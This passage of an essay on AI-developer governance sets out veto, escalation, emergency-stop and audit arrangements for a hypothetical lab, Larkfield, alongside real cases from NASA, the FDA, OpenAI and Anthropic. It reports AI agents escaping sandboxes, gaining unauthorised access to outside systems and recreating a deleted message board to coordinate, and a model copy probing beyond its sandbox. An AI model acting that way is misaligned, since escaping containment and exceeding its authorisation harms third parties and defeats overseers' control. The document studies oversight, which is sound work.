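| Independent board committee | Days to weeks | Mostly second-hand | Little to gain from a launch | To the full board and whoever appoints it | Waivers and irreversible decisions |
| Safety officer with a veto | Hours | Deep on the tests | More blame for disasters than for delays, but an employee | One name for each refusal | A defined condition that evidence can settle |

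OpenAI's guidelines for training runs come close to the best case for an executive committee. The reviewers who can each veto a run reportedly include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The dissent report gives them evidence that the training team didn't choose. But if all three owe their jobs to the chief executive and know what he wants, their votes may be much less independent than their titles suggest.

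A committee can also leave nobody feeling responsible. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this comes with shared decisions, because each person's judgement counts for less when more people must approve. The guidelines partly address this by making the senior leader in charge of a run directly answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by including safety in performance reviews. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and want a named person, never a committee, to own each decision.

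An independent committee has the fewest conflicts of interest, but it can easily end up with little to do. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sets out five choices for a body meant to promote a company's ethical behaviour: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. The paper also gives examples of companies getting these choices wrong. Google shut down an advisory council a week after announcing it, because of objections to some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

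Schuett and colleagues say such a board might veto or delay a deployment, but warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on it, much as reviewers in a hierarchy become less careful. The same five choices apply to a committee of directors. Larkfield's committee decides on waivers and can halt any grade A approval. It is part of the company's board, so its decisions bind the chief executive. Its three members own no shares, and at least one must be able to read a test report without help. Two members can halt a release, but all three must agree to a waiver. The committee has two staff of its own and money for outside tests.

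### Independent engineers at NASA

Much of the case for a safety officer with real power comes from the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke apart on its return 16 days later, killing all seven crew. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. As with *Challenger*, the engineers had to prove that there was a danger.

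The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board objected that the people running the shuttle programme were responsible for its schedule and costs and also granted waivers from its safety requirements. It urged NASA to create an independent technical authority, funded directly from headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority alone would grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch.

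An effective veto requires more than giving a safety manager a seat in the meeting. A manager who can refuse a launch but not a waiver has little protection, because the launch team can have the requirement waived. The source of her budget matters for the same reason. Larkfield's head of safety still reports to the chief executive day to day, but the board committee now sets her pay and budget and has sole power to dismiss her.

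Independent engineers could still be overruled. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against a shuttle launch because foam might come off again. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, decided to launch, and the flight succeeded. He reasoned that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight's success doesn't prove that he was right to take the risk. But unlike the warning about *Challenger*'s seals, the objection reached the person who made the decision, and he was accountable for rejecting it.

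### Overruling reviewers in writing

The US Food and Drug Administration had a dispute of this kind in 2016 over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The main study had only 12 patients. The agency's reviewers concluded that the drug raised the level of a missing muscle protein too little to suggest a benefit. Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug centre, disagreed and wrote a memorandum explaining why she would approve it.

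Ellis Unger, who headed the office that reviewed the drug, appealed. An internal board on scientific disputes examined the case and reported to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who let Woodcock's decision stand. The agency approved the drug that September, on condition that its maker run another trial, and published the main memoranda from both sides.

The arrangement had strengths. Unger could take his objection past the person who had overruled him without resigning or going to a newspaper. Anyone can now read what the reviewers found and why Woodcock rejected their conclusion. A chief executive who had to write a memorandum like Woodcock's before launching a model would at least have to work out which part of the safety team's case she thought was wrong.

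The process also had flaws that a developer could avoid. Unger objected that Woodcock had involved herself early and reached a view before his reviewers had finished. During the dispute, Woodcock raised the company's need for money to continue its research, which has no bearing on whether a drug works. The further trial ran years past its original deadline while doctors went on prescribing the drug. The appeal took about two months, which is tolerable for a drug but far too long when a decision must be made within five days.

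At Larkfield, anyone who might overrule the testers stays out of their work until the testers have written down their findings. A memorandum overruling them must name the finding or judgement it rejects, give reasons and state what new evidence would reverse the decision. If a release depends on a later test, access to the model ends automatically if that test is overdue, so the company has to act to keep the model available.

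The chief executive makes the final decision on whether a release is worth making, but she cannot lift a safety veto. The head of safety can withdraw the veto if the evidence changes. Otherwise, the release needs a waiver from the board committee. This arrangement should be faster than sending every decision to the board, and it gives the committee a narrow question that part-time directors can answer.

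### Escalation, absence and conflicts of interest

A disagreement at Larkfield goes up one level at a time, first to the chief executive and then to the board committee. The two sides write a single page stating what they agree on and exactly where they differ, and each adds its argument in its own words. Nobody in between may edit or summarise the page or the arguments. Under a rule like this, NASA would have seen that the Thiokol engineers still opposed the launch.

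Each level has 24 hours to answer, after which the disagreement moves up automatically and the release waits. Otherwise, a manager who disliked an objection could ignore it until launch. Anyone may escalate a disagreement, and managers may not punish them for doing so in good faith. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the line. They would also keep objectors' names out of the public summary, which makes it easier for junior employees to speak up.

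Every decider and veto holder names a deputy in advance from outside the team proposing the decision. If neither answers within four hours, the decision goes up a level, and the lack of an answer never counts as approval. If a veto holder is absent, the committee must appoint a substitute within a day so that the release isn't delayed indefinitely.

Almost everyone at the company owns shares, so excluding all shareholders for conflicts of interest would leave nobody who knew the model. Larkfield instead uses the committee as an outside check on decisions made by ordinary shareholders. It excludes people from deciding or vetoing when they have a more specific interest, such as a bonus tied to the launch date, a family member at a customer, or a role in building the safeguard under review. They can still give evidence, and often should.

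A waiver covers one version of one model for at most 30 days. The person who asks for it can't grant it, and the committee can't grant a second one for the same threshold until the company has repeated the full tests. At NASA, six waivers in a row for the shuttle's seals turned an exception into normal practice.

### Anyone may stop, fewer may restart

An emergency stop needs the opposite rule from a release, so that any one person on duty can order it. Suppose three people are on duty, and each would order a stop in 80 per cent of real emergencies and in 10 per cent of false alarms. Under this rule, 99.2 per cent of real emergencies lead to a stop, but so do 27.1 per cent of false alarms. The earlier figures for unanimity apply here in reverse, because a job that anyone can stop continues only if everyone lets it.

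The company can tolerate this many false alarms because it can reverse a stop, so a false alarm doesn't have to end a project. Larkfield therefore lets anyone on duty, not only the duty engineer, stop a job, and a person who does so in good faith doesn't have to justify it first.

OpenAI's September escape shows why it must be clear who has the power to act. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so detection took up little of the two and a half hours before the shutdown. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. With that much warning, someone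 who knew she was allowed to act would have plenty of time to do so.

Software can trigger some stops without waiting for a person. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that the monitor, itself an AI model, can send the stop instruction. If the control system fails, it denies every request for model output. According to Raj, each research job has an identity number, and the system that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission to continue.

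Restarting calls for more thought than stopping because it brings back the possible danger and tends to happen when people are tired and behind schedule. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after the September escape, it changed the conditions by cutting its models off from the internet, according to The Insider. At Larkfield, only someone at a higher level than the person who ordered the stop, and outside the team running the job, can restart it. Whoever restarts it must record what caused the alarm and what has changed. The head of safety makes this decision for a training run. The chief executive makes it for internal use or a released model, subject to the usual vetoes.

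### The completed register

Two entries have changed since Larkfield assigned its decisions according to what people know. Anyone on duty can now order an emergency stop, and the board committee now grants waivers instead of the chief executive. Under the old entry, she could have requested a waiver and approved it herself.

| Decision | Grade | Decider | Advisers | Veto holders | If nobody decides in time |
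|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a frontier training run | B | Evaluation manager in routine cases, otherwise head of safety | Head of research | Head of security | The run pauses |
| Deploy internally with tools | A | Chief executive | Heads of research and product | Heads of safety and security, board committee | Staff keep the older model |
| Give limited outside access | B | Head of security | Head of product | Head of safety | No new organisation joins |
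| Make a general hosted release | A | Chief executive | Heads of research and product, lawyers, outside testers | Heads of safety and security, board committee | The release waits |
| Publish the weights | A | Chief executive | The same, and outside specialists | Heads of safety and security, board committee | The weights stay private |
| Make a minor update | C | Engineer | Product team | None, but safety staff can regrade it | The old version stays |
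| Waive or lower a safety threshold | A | Board committee, unanimously | Chief executive, heads of safety and security | None beyond the committee | The threshold stands |
| Make an emergency stop | A | Anyone on duty | None needed | None | The job stops |

Only three names appear in the veto columns, and all three appear together only for grade A approvals. For minor updates, a veto's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. The outcome in the last column is always the more cautious one, which gives people who want a release a reason to answer questions quickly.

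### A contested release, day by day

Heron's final test results arrive on a Monday morning. The head of product has promised customers general access that Friday, and 50 organisations already have limited access.

On Monday, the testers report that in two attempts out of five, a team acting as a skilled attacker used Heron to break into the mock hospital network. Both successes relied on a new tool that lets the model work on one task for 12 hours without supervision. The evaluation manager sends the full results to everyone listed in the general-release row, who have until noon on Tuesday to write their opinions separately. The head of product notes in hers that part of her bonus depends on Friday's launch. This doesn't disqualify her from advising.

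On Tuesday, the heads of product and research both favour launching with extra monitoring. The head of security is on a long flight, so her deputy confirms in writing that he is not using the security veto. The head of safety vetoes the release because Heron has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. A majority rule would have allowed the release.

The head of product argues that the result is unfair because the testers had switched off the filters that customers would have. This is a question of fact, so it goes to a second team, which has 24 hours to repeat the two successful attacks with the filters on.

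At 2.10 on Wednesday morning, a monitor shows the second team's job contacting an address outside the mock network. The engineer on duty doesn't recognise the address and stops the job. At seven the product team asks him to restart it because of the deadline, and he says he can't. By ten the head of safety has traced the address to one of Larkfield's own logging servers, which someone had forgotten to list. She adds it to the list, records the cause and restarts the job. The false alarm has delayed the job by eight hours, and nobody asks the engineer to justify stopping it.

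That evening the second team gets into the network with the filters on. The finding now binds the chief executive.

**On Thursday**, she proposes to release Heron without the 12-hour tool. The testers had also made five attempts without it during the final tests, and all of them failed. The head of safety replies that five is too few. If attackers could succeed one time in five, five failures in a row would still happen by chance 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Larkfield's testing rule requires 14 failures, which would happen by chance only 4 per cent of the time. The head of safety keeps her veto, now on the ground that the testers haven't adequately tested the new version.

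The chief executive asks the board committee for a waiver so that the new version can go out on Friday while the remaining tests continue. One member advises a hospital group that wants to buy access, so she steps aside and an alternate takes her place. The committee hears the chief executive and the head of safety together, then the head of safety alone. Two members would grant a waiver for two weeks. The third thinks an attacker needs only a few days and that the remaining tests will take less than three weeks. A waiver needs all three votes, so the veto stands.

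On Friday, the chief executive signs a decision to delay the general release and tells customers herself. The record contains the committee's reasons and the head of product's full argument. The head of security, back from her flight, admits 20 more organisations to the limited trial without the 12-hour tool, and the head of safety does not object. The trial now has 70 organisations, below its limit of 100.

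The delay costs Larkfield about $4 million a week, or $12 million over three weeks. By the earlier arithmetic, unanimity would be worth that price if a bad release cost more than about $270 million. That threshold is based on only one model in ten being unsafe, and it leaves out the two successful attacks, which strengthen the case for waiting.

Nearly three weeks later, the testers finish nine more attempts without the tool, all of which fail. The head of safety withdraws her veto, and the other veto holders confirm that they have no objection. The chief executive approves the release without the tool and writes her name and a review date six months away in the register. When the product team later asks to add the tool, the request goes back to the testers as a major update.

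## Testing whether the authority holds in practice

Larkfield delayed Heron because everyone followed the register, including a chief executive who wanted to launch. In a real dispute, people may not follow it. For a refusal to hold, the bad news has to reach someone who understands it (information), and the objection has to reach a person who can act on it (escalation). That person has to be free to say no (independence), and the company then has to do what they decided (enforcement).

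Outsiders rarely learn how these steps work inside a developer. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", since companies don't have to publish much. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the few times something went wrong in public.

### Five failures or alleged failures, and a refusal that held

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later he returned. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Nobody disputes these events, but according to Stokel-Walker, people still disagree about what drove them. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI's summary of that review added that the directors had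 acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The board had formal authority to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but it couldn't enforce the decision because it couldn't run the company if staff and investors refused to accept it. The dispute was apparently not about a release, but it matters for releases because a board's power over a launch ultimately depends on being able to remove a chief executive who ignores the board's decisions. A board that wants to keep that power should decide beforehand who would take over and what it could tell the staff.

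In another case, a model reportedly reached users without the required approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to approve deployments of OpenAI's most capable models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Enforcement failed here too, because the people running the test could start it without approval. A company can easily check for this kind of failure by comparing when a model first answered a user with when it was approved.

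In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its security standard for models of that class. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. Anthropic had listed the amendment in the policy's public version history, and the standard still required protection against criminal groups and corporate spies.

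The amendment may have been reasonable, since weights are very hard to defend against an engineer who works with them every day. Nobody outside Anthropic has established whether the company would have failed the older standard on launch day. The doubt is about independence, because the chief executive helped approve releases and could also propose amendments, although the board had to approve the amendments. Comparing Anthropic's defences with both wordings, as Larkfield does for capability thresholds, would have shown whether the amendment affected the company's compliance.

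In 2026, OpenAI had the relevant information for about two months before anyone there understood it. Rosenbacke and colleagues relay the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. In May, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in training and evaluation, but they didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach. At one point OpenAI set up a fresh version of a service the agents relied on and erased the board where they left each other messages. The agents made another within days of the evaluations resuming.

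The findings, as relayed, do not show whom the engineers told in May, so it would be unfair to say that anyone suppressed a warning. People usually escalate only what they recognise as serious, and Garicano's hierarchy has the same weakness. A deadline for explaining odd traffic would have helped more than a rule about reporting serious incidents, because nobody yet knew that the traffic was a serious incident. Better monitors help, but someone still has to work out what an unfamiliar alert means.

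In response to the news, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. A company that can search all its records should therefore do so, because spot checks are likely to miss rare failures.

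OpenAI did better in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI held back an improvement that many customers would have noticed.

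The Associated Press (2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers and describes the decision as a delay. On that account, information and escalation worked, and so did enforcement, because the company held the model back. The case is weaker evidence of independence. Refusing a launch is much easier when the chief executive agrees, and the published accounts don't identify who made the decision or suggest that anyone senior wanted to launch. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due to meet the president the next day, so a launch would have been awkward anyway.

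California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI is an attempt to enforce from outside the company. OpenAI itself has reported on the Hugging Face breach, but the attorney general's claims about 80 incidents and the company's culture remain allegations. ITPro reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in the same week as the suit. The agreements change the company's practice but do not answer the allegations.

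Even if the state proves all 80 incidents, the total won't show which step failed. A developer that records every minor escape will have a longer list than one that records only disasters, and may be the safer of the two. It would be more useful to know how many of the 80 reached the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and how long they took. A court can order changes, but it usually acts after the harm.

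### Warning signs

Some failures of authority show up in ordinary records. An approval may be dated after the launch, or someone may have edited a threshold in the weeks before a model would have crossed it. Staff may repeatedly close the same unexplained alert as minor. None of these proves misconduct, since a sensible edit can happen to come just before a launch, but each is worth asking about.

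A full record can also be misleading, because a company can truthfully say it has a procedure even when the procedure does little. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about objections that staff write down only after the decision, which make it look as though someone considered them in time to change it. They also warn about exceptions in an outside assessor's contract that grow until they cover the parts that matter, and about lists of conditions for a stop that could never be met.

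### A name, a date, a number and a stop

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a way to tell whether an authority works in practice or is only well described. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still make a difference, and who are accountable if they fail to. The researchers want every developer to explain publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

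An answer must have four parts to count. It must name a person who owned the decision, since nobody can ask a committee afterwards why it said yes. It must give the date when the arrangement took or will take effect. It must include a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions people challenged or how long checking took. And it must describe a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer. A company that has done neither can still pass by admitting it, because "we have not yet stopped anything" is a better answer than a description of a process.

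Larkfield could answer for its safety veto by naming its head of safety and giving the date the board adopted the register. It could add that she has vetoed one general release, Heron's, and that the veto stood for almost three weeks. A claim like "safety has a strong voice in our launches" would fail on all four parts.

The authors consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. Suppose Larkfield makes 60 grade A and B decisions a year for two years, and people challenge 20 of them each year. In the first year, one decision changes and the company has to stop five. In the second, eight change and it has to stop one. The increase in changed decisions suggests that Larkfield now fixes problems before a stop is needed, although the fall in stops alone could look as if the safety staff had lost their power.

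A high number of stops may mean that reviewers are alert or that teams bring them badly prepared proposals. A low number may mean that proposals are good or that people have given up objecting, so the number of challenges has to be reported alongside the number of stops.

Proposers can influence the count of changed decisions. Larkfield's product team, for example, might add a feature it never expected to keep, then drop it when the head of safety objects. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the changes to see whether they addressed the objection. Removing the 12-hour tool from Heron and retesting the model did, whereas moving the launch from Friday to Monday would not have.

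A review should also judge how the decision was made rather than how it turned out. Rosenbacke and colleagues would check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. If reviews judged only outcomes, people would avoid difficult decisions, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

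The proposal also calls for publishing how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. Suppose Heron took 300 days to build and 40 to check, and its successor takes 150 and 60. The time to check has risen from 13 to 40 per cent of the time to build. No particular percentage marks a loss of control, and a long review can be a bad one. The proposal's greatest concern is "review debt", which for Larkfield would mean training the successor while important questions about Heron remain open. Under the proposal, each developer would write down in advance what it must finish before it takes the next step.

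A company would have to do fairly little at first. It can publish names, dates and numbers without its rivals' agreement and without slowing down, and the authors leave binding powers to later contracts and laws. They support their proposals mostly by analogy with other fields, such as banking and aviation. They concede that no theory they cite establishes that the measures will work, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. But the four-part test takes little effort, and it would expose an empty claim regardless of who sells the review tools.

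One rehearsed stop doesn't prove much. An arrangement that fails one time in four will still pass a single drill 75 per cent of the time, but it will pass ten in a row only about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). The ten drills also have to differ, because repeating one scenario shows only that staff can handle that scenario.

### Three lines and an internal auditor

Somebody inside the company has to run these tests, and it shouldn't be the people whose authority is being tested. Other industries usually handle this with the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Staff in the first line provide the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line supplies expertise and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which takes no direct part in the company's core work and tells the board whether the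 other two are doing their jobs. Outside auditors and regulators add a further check.

At Larkfield, the heads of research and product belong to the first line, the heads of safety and security belong mostly to the second, and nobody has been in the third. The head of safety can't serve as the third line because she holds a veto and restarts training runs, so she would be auditing her own decisions.

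*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for this third line at AI companies. Internal audit here means a permanent team that reports directly to the board and evaluates how well the company manages risk. If a model test found that Heron can break into a hospital network, internal audit would check whether that result reached everyone who was supposed to see it. In Schuett's view, the team could also find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and be a contact for whistleblowers.

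A whistleblower might need such a contact even where the written rules are good, because without an audit, employees have only the company's word that it follows them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to escalate concerns promptly and promises to protect people who raise them in good faith. An auditor can test both commitments by measuring how long managers took to escalate concerns and tracking the careers of the people who raised them.

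Schuett also sets out three limits of internal audit. It adds friction, senior management can capture it, and it works only if the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. The third limit is serious at a frontier developer because few career auditors could tell a good test of a model's honesty from a bad one. Capture is a familiar problem, and a branch of internal audit research deals with how hard auditors find it to stay independent of management.

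The evidence for internal audit is encouraging but indirect. Studies of other companies link it to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have an audit team. Schuett found no earlier investigation of its benefits and limits at frontier AI developers. He argues that internal audit is an obvious first step that developers should take, though it might not be enough.

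Larkfield appoints two internal auditors, one from a bank and one who used to test models. They report to the board's audit committee rather than its safety committee, because the safety committee grants waivers and the auditors have to check those waivers too.

### Outside assessors in the building

An internal auditor is still an employee, but in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with an employee's access. Anthropic described its progress on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

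OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research improves on its earlier practice. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Under the new terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo states in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the right to discuss the limits of its own work was an essential condition.

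These outside groups still have much less access than employees do. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine the company's alignment tests. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. Goodfire's work mainly benefits OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

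Time may limit the assessors as much as access does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The article also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the article's critical tone is unsurprising, but the terms it criticises largely match those the assessors have published.

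The sharpest dispute is over whom the assessors may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

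The rule matters most for failures like the one in May. An engineer who had seen strange traffic and thought her manager had dismissed it too quickly would have to let the company know she was talking to an outsider, and she might well decide not to talk. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

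Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's ostensible reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that he believed Altman had already promised. Losing their jobs gave the three reason to be critical, but they had also seen the process from the inside. The dismissals, justified or not, may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, as thezvi points out.

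None of the first OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of such an evaluator. This is the largest gap for release authority, because even if Apollo established that a model doesn't work against its developers, nobody outside would know whether a contrary finding would have stopped a launch. The most relevant work may come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce plan a further assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

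METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

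Not every evaluator at Anthropic has these rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and only the highest resembles an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. NDTV also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still want the company to invite them back.

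Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors and find that the evaluators work inside the company but lack a supervisor's powers. A bank must pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. They propose that developers pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, and that a supervisor outside the chief executive's control be able to stop a short list of actions. But powers alone would not be enough. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

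### Eight checks for Larkfield

Larkfield's auditors design checks that anyone could repeat. For most checks, they draw 30 decisions at random from the past year's register. If one decision in ten had a defective record, a sample of 30 would miss them all only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). The auditors examine every general release and every waiver, because there are so few.

| Check | What the auditors do | Passing result |
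|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ask the person named in each record, without notice, what they decided and why | All 30 confirm the decision and had the authority to make it that day |
| Order of events | Compare system logs with the times on the approvals | No model reached a user, inside or outside the company, before its approval |
| Emergency stop | Hold ten different unannounced drills, at least five of them at night | Each time, someone on duty stops the job within 30 minutes without asking a manager |
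| Standing veto | Have the chief executive order a mock launch while a veto stands | The engineer refuses, the release system blocks the launch, and the board committee hears of it that day |
| Escalation | Trace every objection that went above a department head | The final decider received the objector's own words, and no level held them for more than 24 hours |
| Unexplained alerts | Search all the monitoring records and list every alert that staff closed as minor | Each has a written cause that an engineer from another team accepts, or went to the head of safety within two weeks |
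| Changed rules | Apply the old and new wording of every amended threshold to the last three models | No answer changes, unless the board committee approved the edit as a threshold change |
| Objections | Read every challenge, compare the proposal before and after it, and interview the objector in private | Each has a written reply from before the decision, every claimed change deals with the objection, and no objector lost pay or position for it |

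The mock launch is the most uncomfortable of these checks, and the chief executive has to agree to take part. In an afternoon, it tests whether people follow the written authority when the most powerful person in the company wants something else, which OpenAI's board found out in 2023. The engineer must not know that it is a drill, so the auditors use a harmless test model, and one of them stands by to cancel the launch if nobody else does.

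A passing result doesn't guarantee that the authority will hold in practice. People may behave better in a year when they expect auditors, and a drill can't reproduce the loss of a $12 million launch. Larkfield's auditors vary the dates and tell the audit committee which checks they could not complete.

In the first year, Larkfield passes six of the eight tests. It fails the emergency stop because a night engineer spent 40 minutes trying to reach her manager before stopping the job. She had read the rule but didn't believe it applied to her. Larkfield also fails the search of old alerts, because the search turns up 11 that staff had closed as "network noise" without finding a cause. Ten were harmless, but the other came from a copy of Heron that, four months earlier, had spent a weekend trying to reach a server outside its sandbox.
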